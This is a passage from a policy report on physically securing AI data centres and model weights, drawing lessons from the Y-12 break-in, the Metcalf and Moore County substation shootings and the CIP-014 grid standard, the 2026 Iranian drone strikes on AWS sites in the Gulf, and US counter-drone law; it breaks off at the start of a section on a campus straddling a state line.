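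Y-12 covered these gaps with compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes for broken equipment, such as sending an officer to check each alarm in an area with no working camera. This is reasonable for a night or two, but if each visit took 15 minutes, 200 alarms a day would need 50 hours of patrol time, or about two officers doing nothing else around the clock. Y-12 was also cutting patrols while it relied more on officers to make up for broken equipment. After the National Nuclear Security Administration told the guard company to plan for less money, the company ended nightly patrols inside the area, reduced the number of roving patrols and planned to cut 70 jobs.

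Neile Miller, then the agency's second-in-command, told the House Armed Services Committee that the substitutes became permanent because they were often cheaper for the contractor than repairs, and because analysts approved them one at a time without considering their combined effect on the site. Officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody worked out whether the faults together left a whole area exposed.

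An AI developer could avoid this by giving every temporary measure an expiry date and requiring approval from someone who isn't responsible for the maintenance budget to extend it. It should also recalculate the probability of interruption without counting any broken equipment, because a site with a probability of 0.94 as designed may have a much lower one when two cameras are down.

### Two contractors and a distant supervisor

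The company B&W Y-12 operated the site and maintained its cameras and sensors, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate government contract. The guards therefore depended on equipment that they could not repair or order anyone else to repair. If B&W Y-12 delayed repairing a camera, WSI-Oak Ridge's guards had to do the extra work.

The same division affected an $85 million programme to install new security technology. Maintenance workers had to install the new equipment while maintaining the old, with no extra staff, so the repair backlog grew. The guard company raised many concerns and sometimes recommended delay. A joint working group agreed that several of the issues mattered for security, but the operator's project manager classed many of them as enhancements to be made later. He could not tell the DOE Office of Inspector General exactly how many had been dealt with before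 the break-in.

Federal officials could have settled such disputes, but those at Y-12 believed they could no longer intervene if the contractor had identified a fault and put a compensatory measure in place, and the cameras stayed broken. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led a task force on the agency's security organisation, found an "eyes on, hands off" approach. A senior agency official later disputed that this policy had ever applied to security. Miller told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that nobody had set out to stop oversight, though she agreed with all of Finan's findings.

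Supervisors also relied heavily on contractors' assessments of themselves. For the 2011 financial year, the agency rated the operator's security work "excellent" in an evaluation that the operator had drafted, which contributed to a $51 million fee. In 2008, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had given itself a passing grade on physical security and the federal managers on site had agreed, according to Congressman Cliff Stearns in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). Independent testers then gave its guard force the lowest possible rating. The SL5 draft's plan to let a company's own security officer accredit its building carries the same risk.

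Dividing security work is hard to avoid at a data centre, where a landlord may own the cameras, an alarm company may monitor them and a third firm may employ the guards. The developer can still write repair deadlines into the contracts, require a list of faults at every shift change, and name one person who can order a repair or stop work in the data hall until the repair is done.

### What changed, and who lost their jobs

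Workers quickly repaired cameras, reduced false alarms and added barriers around the uranium building, and the guard company cancelled its job cuts. Managers suspended nuclear operations until the whole workforce had taken extra security training. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that by March 2013 Y-12 was repairing cameras in 6.5 hours on average.

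Six senior managers at the two contractors retired or lost their posts. Five guards were dismissed, demoted or suspended without pay. The department relieved its top three nuclear security officials at headquarters of those duties and reassigned or removed three federal staff at the site. Congressman Michael Turner, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee hearing in September 2012, complained that reassignment and retirement did not amount to accountability.

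The agency first put the guard contract under B&W Y-12, the company that had neglected the camera repairs, while asking it to show why it should keep its own contract. The agency later terminated the guard company's contract and chose a new operator for the site, which may not subcontract security. Miller expected the merged arrangement to cost more but thought the divided one had become too risky.

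Y-12 had trouble improving its security after the break-in. During an inspection, a copy of the next day's security knowledge test was found in a guard official's patrol vehicle, and inspectors had to rewrite the test. The DOE Office of Inspector General later found that the email distributing the test had included no specific instructions for keeping it secret. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes a later audit which found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on security upgrades without a comprehensive plan for making its systems work together. Project managers and consultants concluded that the systems needed "extensive reengineering".

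### The criminal case

Prosecutors first charged the activists with trespass, a misdemeanour, and with damaging government property. When they refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespass charge with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them of sabotage and property damage. The judge sentenced the two men to 62 months each in prison and Rice to 35 months.

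In May 2015, the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one. The law required an intent to interfere with the national defence, which the majority interpreted as the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself against attack. The majority held that cutting fences and hanging banners did not show that intent, even at a site that makes weapon parts. The dissenting judge thought a jury could reasonably find it in the activists' own statements about disarmament. The property convictions stood, but the court sent the case back for new sentences and noted that the recommended terms would probably be much shorter than the time already served.

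The threat of prison does little to deter people who plan to surrender, and both men already had convictions for damaging government property. Containment would not have helped either, since the activists did not plan to leave. They caused about $8,000 of damage, but the government shut the site for 15 days to investigate. A shutdown of that length would waste $72 million of computing time for the AI developer in the earlier cost examples.

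### Could they have taken the uranium?

The activists never tried to enter the building, so the break-in did not test its walls and doors or whether the guards could win a fight. Sanchez, a severe critic of the site's security, called the building "extremely robust" in her statement to the House Armed Services Committee. Thieves would still have had to break in, collect the uranium and escape a force with armoured vehicles, so the case does not show that anyone could have stolen it.

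But the activists did get past the outer layers of security. If guards believe no alarm until attackers reach the wall, only the delay from the building itself counts. The agency had also dropped a planned barrier outside the building during construction. One official defended that decision by citing the building's other security features, while others blamed the budget. The walls also can't help until somebody realises that an attack is under way, and the officers had mistaken the hammering on the wall for maintenance. Explosives would have been harder to mistake for maintenance, but the attackers would already have been at the wall with their equipment when they set them off.

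Finan told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that managers had assumed a force able to fight terrorists could handle anything less, so they never examined lesser threats. An AI developer preparing for a state's best operatives could make the same mistake with protesters, who are more likely to turn up. It could also take too much comfort from Y-12's inner walls. Such walls protect well against theft only if they can hold intruders, unaided, until responders arrive, and the SL5 draft doesn't specify how long a data hall's walls must hold. They protect even less against sabotage, because a data centre's transformers, generators and cooling equipment often stand outside the building.

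## The 2013 Metcalf attack and the grid security rule that followed

On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and did about $15 million of damage from outside the fence, whereas the activists at Y-12 had to cross the site to reach the uranium building. A substation is a yard of transformers and switches that changes the voltage of electricity as it passes between power lines. Metcalf, which belonged to the private utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had a fence alarm and cameras but no guards, so it depended on the county sheriff.

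### The shooting and the police response

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, later reconstructed the night. Fugere (2014), in *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security*, gave these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:58 a.m. | Someone cuts an AT&T fibre-optic cable near the site |
| 1:07 a.m. | Someone cuts a second cable, owned by Level 3 |
| 1:37 a.m. | The fence alarm goes off |
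| 1:38 a.m. | The first transformer alarm goes off |
| 1:41 a.m. | A 911 caller reports shooting |
| 1:51 a.m. | Police arrive |

The shooting probably began before the fence alarm. KPBS (2014), citing an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the shooting lasted 19 minutes and that the gunmen left a minute before the first police car arrived, which would put the first shots at about 1:31. Another version of the regulator's slides, CPUC's *PG&E Metcalf Incident* (2014), puts the 911 call at 1:30, which would make the police response time 21 minutes instead of ten. Tellus Venture's account of the regulator's hearing supports the ten-minute figure.

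Police arrived 14 minutes after the fence alarm, which would have met the 15-minute response limit for Top Secret papers in a safe. But the alarm gave no warning, because the attack was already under way. The fence did not delay the gunmen either, because they did not need to cross it. Surveillance video described in ABC7's *Attack on South Bay power station called 'terrorism'* shows muzzle flashes, and sparks where bullets hit the chain link.

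The cut telephone cables were the only early sign of the attack. According to Tellus Venture, both telephone companies could tell that they had lost a connection but not where or why, so they did not call the police. A deputy sent ten minutes after the first cut would have reached the substation about 13 minutes before the shooting, assuming a ten-minute drive. It's hard to blame the companies, since telephone cables fail for many innocent reasons, but a site owner is better placed to treat the loss of its own lines as an alarm.

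The *Journal* reported that the officers found everything quiet, could not get past the locked fence, and left after seeing nothing suspicious. NBC Bay Area reported that two deputies later asked why more support took over five hours to arrive. The sheriff's office had told a congresswoman in a letter that the response was well coordinated, but staff who were there told Kovaleski that this was far from the truth (*Sheriff's Staff Calls Response to Metcalf Attack a Debacle*).

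A key to the gate and someone who knew the equipment would have helped the officers find the damage sooner, but would not have saved the transformers. If the officers had arrived ten minutes earlier, they might have saved some, but they would have faced an unknown number of riflemen in the dark.

Investigators had little evidence. The gunmen left more than 100 shell casings without fingerprints, and the video described by ABC7 shows flashes of light. The gunmen also stayed outside, so guards or locked exits could not have contained them. The case was still unsolved 16 months after the attack.

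### What the damage cost

The regulator's incident report, CPUC (2013), records gunshot damage to ten of the 11 transformers in the highest-voltage yard, and all 11 had to be switched off. Fugere counted seven more damaged transformers in a second yard and six damaged circuit breakers, and put the amount of leaked oil at 52,000 gallons. That gives the usual total of 17 damaged transformers, though the other version of the slides lists only three in the second yard, which would make 13.

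Repairs cost $15.4 million and took 27 days. No customer lost power, because grid operators rerouted electricity around the site and asked Silicon Valley power plants to generate more, according to the *Journal* report excerpted by SEJ (2014). The regulator also concluded that PG&E had not broken the state's utility rules (CPUC, 2013). This suggested that a utility could leave such a site unguarded without breaking those rules, so the obvious response was to write a new one.

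While PG&E was upgrading security at Metcalf, burglars cut through the fence in three places. NBC Bay Area reported that, by the utility's own account, nobody had properly addressed the fence alarms. As at Y-12, better sensors did not help because people failed to act on them.

### What CIP-014 requires

In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write a physical security standard. NERC enforces such standards once FERC approves them, and FERC approved the first version of this one, CIP-014, that November. The current version, CIP-014-3, differs little from the previous one. The change removed a requirement to keep compliance evidence on site, according to RTO Insider's *Changes to CIP-014 Receive FERC Approval* (2022).

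The standard is meant to protect only those substations whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation (the grid breaking apart) or cascading (one failure setting off others across a region). NERC's chief executive, Robb (2023), testified to FERC that the standard applied to all 500-kilovolt substations and the overwhelming majority of those at 345 kilovolts. This coverage only means that the owner has to study the site.

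Under the process described in NERC's *Motion to Intervene and Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2023), the owner periodically assesses which of its listed substations are critical, meaning that their loss could have one of those three effects. For each critical substation, the owner evaluates how someone might attack it and writes a security plan to address those threats. The grid operator must do the same for any main control centre that directly controls a critical substation. Substations not judged critical need no plan under CIP-014.

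An unaffiliated reviewer verifies the list of critical substations, and a second outside review covers the threat evaluation and the security plan. The owner can reject a recommendation on its plan but must document its reasons. This process is still more independent than the one in the SL5 draft, which leaves accreditation to the company's own security staff.

The plan must include measures to deter, detect, delay, assess, communicate and respond to threats, along with "law enforcement contact and coordination information". CIP-014 sets no response time and does not require guards. It also does not require owners to seek an agreement with police, which nuclear plants must do. A list of contacts and a description of who calls whom might well be enough to meet the law enforcement requirement.

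Texas RE, the body that enforces NERC's standards in most of Texas, recommends in *Physical Security* that owners coordinate their response with local police and exercise the plan periodically. These are best practices rather than requirements of CIP-014, so an owner could comply without knowing how quickly police would arrive.

The standard may not require a plan for a substation like Metcalf. At 500 kilovolts, Metcalf is among the substations that owners must study, but the grid survived the attack without an outage. The study must consider the loss of the whole substation under more demanding conditions than those on the April night of the attack, so owners could still judge such a site critical.

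### Moore County and the evidence since

On 3 December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. Operators also had to power down five undamaged substations, and about 42,000 customers lost electricity during a cold spell, according to Robb. Other accounts give the number as 45,000. The Secure the Grid Coalition, which campaigns for stronger grid protection, noted in its *Motion to Intervene* (2023) that nobody had been arrested by mid-2023.

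The Metcalf attack damaged more equipment than the Moore County attack, but only Moore County had a blackout, because power could not be rerouted to its customers as easily. CIP-014 is meant to protect the stability of the wider grid, so an attack can cut off power to a whole county and still fall outside the standard's purpose.

Besides the Moore County attack, Robb described attacks on six substations in Oregon and Washington that November, five of which disrupted power, and further damage around Seattle and Tacoma at Christmas. Utility Dive reported more than 14,000 outages from the Christmas attacks. In the same year, someone shot through the fence of another PG&E substation, in Kern County, California. KQED reported that deputies and a PG&E worker arrived shortly after the trouble began, but that investigators found no suspect or motive.

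Police stopped one plot in advance through intelligence work, which gave them more warning than a fence alarm could have. In February 2023 federal prosecutors charged two people with planning to attack substations around Baltimore.

National counts don't show whether CIP-014 has helped. Utilities reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents to the industry's information-sharing centre in 2022, 10.5 per cent more than in 2021. Using reports to the Energy Department, Secure the Grid Coalition (2023) counted 1,072 power disturbances from physical attacks between January 2010 and June 2023, or about 1.5 a week. The first count includes a lot of minor vandalism, and both include sites that CIP-014 does not cover. Hale (2023) reported that incidents causing a measurable outage rose 71 per cent from 2021 to 2022. Much of that rise reflects an unusually quiet 2021, since the 2022 figure was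 only 20 per cent higher than the 2020 figure.

Compliance checks give more direct evidence about the standard. In the study that FERC ordered after Moore County, NERC found that owners assessed their substations inconsistently. Some could not justify their choices or produce the technical studies NERC expected. These faults are serious because an owner that wrongly finds a substation not critical does not have to apply the rest of the standard to it.

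### The dispute over protecting more sites

FERC had asked NERC whether the standard should cover more substations and whether every substation on the main transmission grid should have a minimum level of protection. In April 2023, NERC recommended neither change but agreed to study both further.

Its case rested largely on cost. Robb told FERC that cameras alone could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at one substation, and that utilities had reported spending $10–15 million on substation security. At an earlier meeting of federal and state regulators, described in NC SPIN's *Federal-state task force grapples with grid protection*, he said the country has more than 50,000 high-voltage substations. If each cost $10–15 million to harden, the total would be $500–750 billion. FERC commissioner Mark Christie called the sum "astronomical" at the same meeting.

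The risk to an average substation is also low. Robb said about 5 per cent of incidents affect the grid, which would be about 85 of those reported in 2022. Even if each had hit a different high-voltage substation, the chance of any one substation being hit that year would have been about 1 in 590. At those odds, spending $15 million to avoid a repair bill like Metcalf's makes little sense unless an outage would do much more harm than the damage to the equipment.

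But this is mainly an argument against hardening everything to the same standard. It is a weak argument against cheaper minimum measures, or against covering substations that serve a hospital or a city with no other supply. At an August 2023 conference, FERC asked whether minimum protections should come in tiers, which would answer much of the cost objection. NERC responded to the general case for a minimum by arguing that local risks vary too much for a uniform standard, and that some utilities can restore service quickly with spare or mobile equipment.

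Some engineers at the conference doubted that hardening was the right aim. Hale reported that a Tennessee Valley Authority executive said her company had gone "all-out" on one substation and probably made it more vulnerable, because it now looked important. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, was trying to reduce its number of critical substations by planning other routes for the power. The Metcalf attack caused no blackout, which supports that approach, but attackers can plan for rerouting. In the Baltimore case, the criminal complaint quoted by the Secure the Grid Coalition records a discussion of which site to hit "to stop rerouting".

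The coalition had petitioned FERC in May 2023 to order a stronger standard within 90 days. It wanted critical sites to be identified using regional grid models, and risk assessments to cover whether a transformer was exposed to gunfire. NERC asked FERC to reject the petition because its own reviews were already under way.

Those reviews took three years to produce a new standard, CIP-014-4, which NERC's board adopted in June 2026 and sent to FERC in July. It requires owners to document their methods and run two kinds of study. A steady-state study tests whether the remaining lines can carry the load once the grid has settled, and a dynamic study tests whether the grid stays stable in the moments after a substation is lost. Owners must also consider substations close enough together for one attack to hit both. IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), from Ontario's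 grid operator, reports that the security plan requirements are substantively unchanged and that NERC does not recommend wider coverage. As of the end of July, FERC had not ruled on the proposal.

### Substations that feed data centres

A data centre's transformers and cooling equipment are often as exposed as those at Metcalf were. Attackers could shoot at them to draw guards to the fence while others head for the server hall to steal the weights. The response plan should keep enough guards at the hall when shots come from outside.

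Faster police can limit the damage from a rifle attack but can't prevent it. Prevention requires a barrier between the shooter and the equipment, such as a solid wall that blocks both the view and the bullets, though a drone could fly over it. Sensors covering the ground beyond the fence could give some warning, if the operator has the right to install them there.

The economics of protecting an AI data centre's power supply differ from those of an ordinary substation. The 100,000 accelerators in the earlier examples cost $4.8 million a day, so 27 days without power would waste about $130 million, and repairs might add $15 million. Protection costing $10–15 million would pay for itself if it removed a 7 to 10 per cent chance of such an attack over the site's life. At the average rate of 1 in 590 a year, the chance over 20 years is about 3 per cent. A famous AI site may attract more attackers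 than an average substation, but a second power supply could be the better purchase because it also helps when equipment fails.

The developer may have no control over the substation that feeds the site. The utility owns the substation, decides whether to post guards there and deals with the police. CIP-014 requires a security plan only if losing the substation would endanger the wider grid, regardless of how valuable the computers it supplies are. A developer can ask for better protection and offer to pay for it, but it has to negotiate this before signing the power contract.

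Two power supplies help only if one attack cannot easily stop both, so they should come from substations that are far apart and follow separate routes. Communications need the same separation, since the Metcalf attackers cut two companies' cables within nine minutes. If an alarm system's two telephone lines share a trench, one cut could disable both, and a radio link would be a better backup.

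## Drone strikes on data centres in 2026 and the law on stopping drones

The gunmen at Metcalf had to come within rifle range, but a drone can cross a border to reach its target. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's cloud-computing data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Guards, fences and alarms could not have stopped them. AP pointed out in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that companies design those measures to keep out intruders, not missiles.

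### What happened to the Amazon sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS) records outages in a public log. AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into at least three "availability zones" of one or more data centres each. The zones in a region have to be far enough apart that one accident should not disable two of them, but all are within 100 kilometres of each other.

The first hit in the UAE came at about 4:30 p.m. local time. AWS wrote that "objects" had struck a data centre, causing sparks and a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power, including the generators. Between 17 and 18 hours later, a second zone began to fail. AWS first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the first hit, when it confirmed that they had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the structures and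 power supply, and water from firefighting caused more damage.

Banking apps and company software in the region stopped working. AWS's storage service was designed to survive the loss of one zone, so it ran normally after the first UAE zone went down, but it began to fail when the second did. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew. On 1 March it expected power to return within hours, and on 2 March it expected repairs to take at least a day. By 30 April the estimate was several months. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and has promised its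 next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

In the earlier cost examples, 100,000 idle accelerators cost their owner $4.8 million a day. At that rate, leaving them idle for the 198 days from the first strike to the September announcement would have cost about $950 million, excluding repairs.

### What Iran claims

AWS has confirmed the March strikes. It has also confirmed that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline, but its log does not include the weapon or the exact cause. Amazon attributed the disruption in Bahrain only to "the ongoing conflict".

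In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data centre infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. It called the attack a response to US air strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guard described the target as Amazon's central data infrastructure in the country. According to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*, nobody had independently verified the claim, and neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented at the time. Even if the claim is true, the missiles did not cause the outage, which had begun three months earlier. They may have destroyed equipment from which engineers still hoped to recover data, but AWS's September update mentions only the damage in March and April.

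Iran's motive is also uncertain. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites supported US military and intelligence work, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report on protecting AI infrastructure. That may be the real reason, or a justification for hitting a civilian business.

In the spring, the Revolutionary Guard threatened other American technology companies that it accused of contributing to the attacks on Iran. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from September, names Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia. Companies take such threats into account when choosing sites, even if Iran never carries them out. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in the report, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare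 the others off."

### Lost service and stolen weights

The strikes are evidence about sabotage and do not show that drones make weights easier to steal. AWS has reported damage and lost data but no theft, and it has not said whether any of the lost data was model weights.

A developer could still lose a model in such an attack if every copy was in one region. In Bahrain, keeping copies in all three zones would not have helped. A backup on another continent would have preserved the model, and it is cheap compared with the machines. The developer can encrypt the backup and keep the key somewhere else.

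The risk of theft rises after the explosion. Firefighters have to enter quickly, but a site that followed the SL5 draft literally would have to find cleared escorts for them first. When the fire department cuts both mains and generator power, alarms, cameras and electronic locks run on batteries until the batteries run out. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, so for a time it did not control its own building. Repair crews then spend months working around damaged drives, which are easy to miscount.

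Cutting the power clears the accelerators' memory but not the drives, so the site should keep its drives encrypted and erase any local keys once the building is damaged. Erasing the keys then causes little extra disruption, because the machines have already stopped.

Moving data in a hurry also creates risks. AWS urged its customers to copy everything to other regions, which was sensible advice for a bank, but a developer that did the same with model weights could leave copies in a data centre that had never met its security rules. The developer should choose and secure an emergency site in advance, and rehearse the move with a file that would be harmless if stolen.

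### What an operator can do

An operator can detect drones with cameras, microphones and radar, but the warning may be short. If a drone flies at 50 metres a second and sensors detect it 5 kilometres away, staff have 100 seconds to get away from the outer walls. Engineers might save a last checkpoint in that time if the system was built to do it that fast. Police ten minutes away would arrive in time only if sensors detected the drone at least 30 kilometres away. Warnings from a national air defence network would give more time, if the government agreed to share them.

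Hardening can limit the damage from a small drone. Screens or solid roofs can protect transformers and cooling equipment, and fire walls can keep a fire from spreading between halls. The water damage at the Amazon sites is a reason to plan drainage and separate the halls, since firefighters will use water if they have to. But Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that data centres can do very little against "a bomb being dropped by an F-16". Building underground would help more, but it adds to an already very high cost and leaves cooling equipment and power lines at the surface.

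Dispersal means spreading machines over several sites so that one strike destroys less. The distance needed between sites depends on the attacker. If three zones each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being down, at least two would be down at the same time about 0.03 per cent of the time. The UAE region lost two zones in less than a day because the same attacker targeted both. Placing zones 100 kilometres apart protects against a fire or flood, but not against a country whose drones can reach all three.

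Dispersal also has drawbacks for a frontier developer that a cloud company can more easily avoid. A training run needs very fast links between accelerators, so splitting it across distant sites slows it down and sends sensitive traffic over cables that no one can guard. Each extra site also needs guards, and at the earlier estimate of $6.6 million a year per site, ten small campuses would cost $66 million a year to guard. This is small compared with the cost of the buildings, so the network is probably the bigger obstacle.

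A complete spare site is the most expensive precaution. The American Security Project describes fully fault-tolerant designs that duplicate the power, cooling and AI hardware. AI capacity costs $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to the *Journal* report in Hindustan Times, so a spare for a one-gigawatt site would cost at least that much. Few developers would leave that much hardware idle. A more realistic plan is to store the weights and latest checkpoints far away and decide which work to drop if a site is lost, such as pausing training so the remaining machines can serve customers.

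Such a plan needs practice. According to Bloomberg Government, operators have had few real opportunities to rehearse switching to another facility.

### What US law forbids

A US data centre owner has few lawful ways to stop an approaching drone. The Federal Aviation Administration treats drones as aircraft, and section 32 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to wilfully damage, destroy or disable an aircraft, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Other laws cover methods that leave the drone intact. In August 2020 the Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security departments and the Federal Communications Commission issued a joint advisory warning private buyers of counter-drone equipment about these laws.

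| Method | Main federal legal risk for a private operator |
|---|---|
| Cameras and microphones aimed at the sky | Usually low |
| Radar | The operator may need a radio licence |
| Receiving the identity signal that most drones must broadcast | Usually low |
| Intercepting the signals between a drone and its pilot | Wiretap law and the law on recording communications data |
| Jamming the drone's radio or satellite navigation | The Communications Act's bans on jammers and interference |
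| Taking over the controls | Computer crime and aircraft piracy laws |
| Shooting or ramming the drone, or catching it in a net | Section 32, as well as state law on firing guns |

A data centre operator can break the law just by detecting a drone, because equipment that reads the drone's control link may record the content of a private communication. This equipment can often locate the pilot, which makes it more useful than a camera, but buyers need legal advice on how a particular product works. Receiving the drone's identity signal is legally safe, but an attacker can switch the signal off.

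These laws also protect people other than the drone's owner. A jammer can disrupt an ambulance radio or an airliner's navigation, and a bullet that misses the drone can hit a bystander. Most drones near a data centre belong to hobbyists, surveyors or journalists. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a guard who shot down a drone carrying a bomb, and the guard might have a defence of necessity. But he would have only seconds to identify the bomb, so a company can't base a response plan on that defence.

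Congress has given named federal agencies exemptions from these laws. Section 124n of title 6 allows the departments of Justice and Homeland Security to track, take control of and, if necessary, destroy drones. The power applies to facilities that the government has identified as high-risk and that relate to particular federal missions, such as guarding federal buildings, prisons and major public events. A private data centre would not normally qualify. The Defense and Energy departments have separate powers for some of their own sites, including, for the Energy Department, sites that store nuclear weapons material, such as the uranium at Y-12.

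### What the 2026 defence act changed

The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, extends the power to disable drones to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. These agencies may disable a drone only if it poses a credible threat. Officers must first complete federal training and certification, and may use only equipment that federal agencies have approved. The FBI runs a training centre for this work in Huntsville, Alabama.

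The Act gives company guards no power to stop drones. A developer that wants drones stopped lawfully therefore has to persuade a police agency to train officers and buy equipment.

The Act's supporters mostly had stadiums, prisons and critical infrastructure in mind, so a data centre's best case for protection is that it is critical infrastructure. Data centres are not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors on the federal list. They fall under several, according to the American Security Project, and no single agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on them. A data centre could still qualify, because the usual statutory definition depends on how much harm the loss of an asset would do to the country. A site that runs hospital or military systems would have a stronger claim than one that trains a commercial model. Before relying on this power, a developer should get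 a written answer from the police and their federal trainers on whether its site qualifies.

The American Security Project recommends making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector and setting a federal minimum for their physical security. A separate sector would give developers one agency to call and strengthen the argument for police protection, but it would not by itself authorise anyone to shoot down a drone. Bloomberg Government reported that, as of April 2026, the Trump administration had not signalled any new security requirements for data centres, which left owners to set their own.

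Even with a clear legal right to stop a drone, police would usually be too late. In the invented example above, the drone arrives 100 seconds after detection, so a trained officer with approved equipment would already have to be on site. An agency might agree to provide an officer for a football final, but a data centre would need one day and night, all year round. The Act could be more useful after a specific threat, or against repeated surveillance flights, because police would have time to prepare for the next one.

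### Relying on another country's forces

Outside the United States, the host country decides who may fire at a drone, and its armed forces normally respond. The developer cannot order them to move a missile battery or insist that they protect its campus before the airport. The stakes are large at the UAE's planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is meant to use 5 gigawatts of power. At $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost at least $250 billion. Officials announced OpenAI as its first tenant, with plans to eventually take a fifth of the capacity. OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the *Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times.

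According to the same report, Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE during the war. If the defenders had stopped 99 per cent of them, at least 28 would still have got through. A large, fixed campus is easy to find, and AI sites tend to be far larger than the cloud facilities that Iran hit. The host government also has to protect power stations, water plants, military bases and its own people, so it may reasonably give a foreign company's data centre lower priority.

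The UAE is reconsidering the design of its project. Officials have suggested underground buildings and drone defences close to the data centres, and Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* also lists dispersed sites and blast-resistant structures. Defences near the campus would shorten the response time, but soldiers would still operate them under national command. In a large attack, the commander might need those interceptors elsewhere.

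The security terms that the US and UAE governments have published are meant mainly to keep advanced chips away from other countries. When the White House announced the AI partnership in May 2025, it said the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and prevent the diversion of American technology. The terms do not promise that either government will defend a particular data centre against air attack. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts them. US forces might still help, but a developer could not rely on it.

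A developer can negotiate some of this before it signs a lease. It can ask the host government for air raid warnings, a named military contact, and a written account of where the campus ranks among the sites to be defended, though that ranking is likely to be secret. It can also agree who may enter after a strike, who controls the power, and who guards the damaged drives. The terms are similar to those in a US nuclear plant's agreement with the police, but a developer has even less leverage over an army than the plant has over the police.

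Relying on the host country's forces can also put the weights at risk. Soldiers who guard the campus know where it is weakest, and their government could order them to seize it. RAND's list of threats includes this kind of military takeover. If the developer keeps the decryption keys outside the country, soldiers who seized a powered-down building would have the machines but could not read the weights. A running data hall would be less safe because the weights in its accelerators are already decrypted. Some developers may decide to run only older or smaller models at a site in a war zone.

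### Who should pay for air defence

Companies that build data centres have several reasons to leave air defence to governments. In most countries they cannot legally buy or fire the weapons, and nobody wants dozens of private firms shooting at aircraft without a common command. A radar or missile battery would also protect nearby homes and power stations, so the company would be paying for its neighbours' defence. And Iran attacked the Amazon sites as part of a war between governments, over which Amazon had no control.

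Under section 50.13 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, reactor owners need not design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States. It would therefore be odd to require data centre companies to prepare for attack by a foreign air force. Some industry figures quoted by Bloomberg Government think data centres may need security closer to that of nuclear plants, but even that standard would not require such preparation.

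One argument for making companies pay for defences is that they choose where to build. A developer that builds in the Gulf for cheap energy, fast permits and state money also accepts the danger of being within 200 miles of Iran. If taxpayers pay for protection against that danger, the company has less reason to build somewhere safer. Missiles and trained crews are also scarce, so using a battery to protect a private campus may leave a city less well defended. The companies can afford to contribute. If a one-gigawatt site worth $50 billion had a 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, its owner's expected loss would be $500 million a year, and the owner should be willing to spend a good part of that on defences that worked.

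A US government promise to protect an American company's campus abroad could also draw the United States into a war, or oblige it to defend a site because of its tenant rather than its military value. Refusing to protect these sites carries risks too. The American Security Project warns that countries may turn to Chinese suppliers if American-linked sites keep attracting attacks. This is plausible but untested, and some American companies are still building. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times.

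Splitting the cost by function seems fairer than having either side pay for everything. The developer would pay for solid roofs, separate power supplies, distant backups and sensors, which it can lawfully own and which mainly protect its property. The host government would command the weapons and could charge the developer for any air-defence battery placed at the campus mainly to protect it. Paying this fee should not give the developer priority over hospitals or homes. A developer that needs guaranteed priority should put its most valuable models in another country.

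## Police and guard powers at a data centre campus on a state line

A data centre developer in the United States has to find out which police force would respond to an incident at its campus. If the campus spans a state line, different forces may be responsible for the gate and the server hall. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has such a campus on the border between Tennessee and Mississippi. SpaceX acquired the campus in 2026 along with xAI, the company that trains the chatbot Grok.

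### What stands on each side

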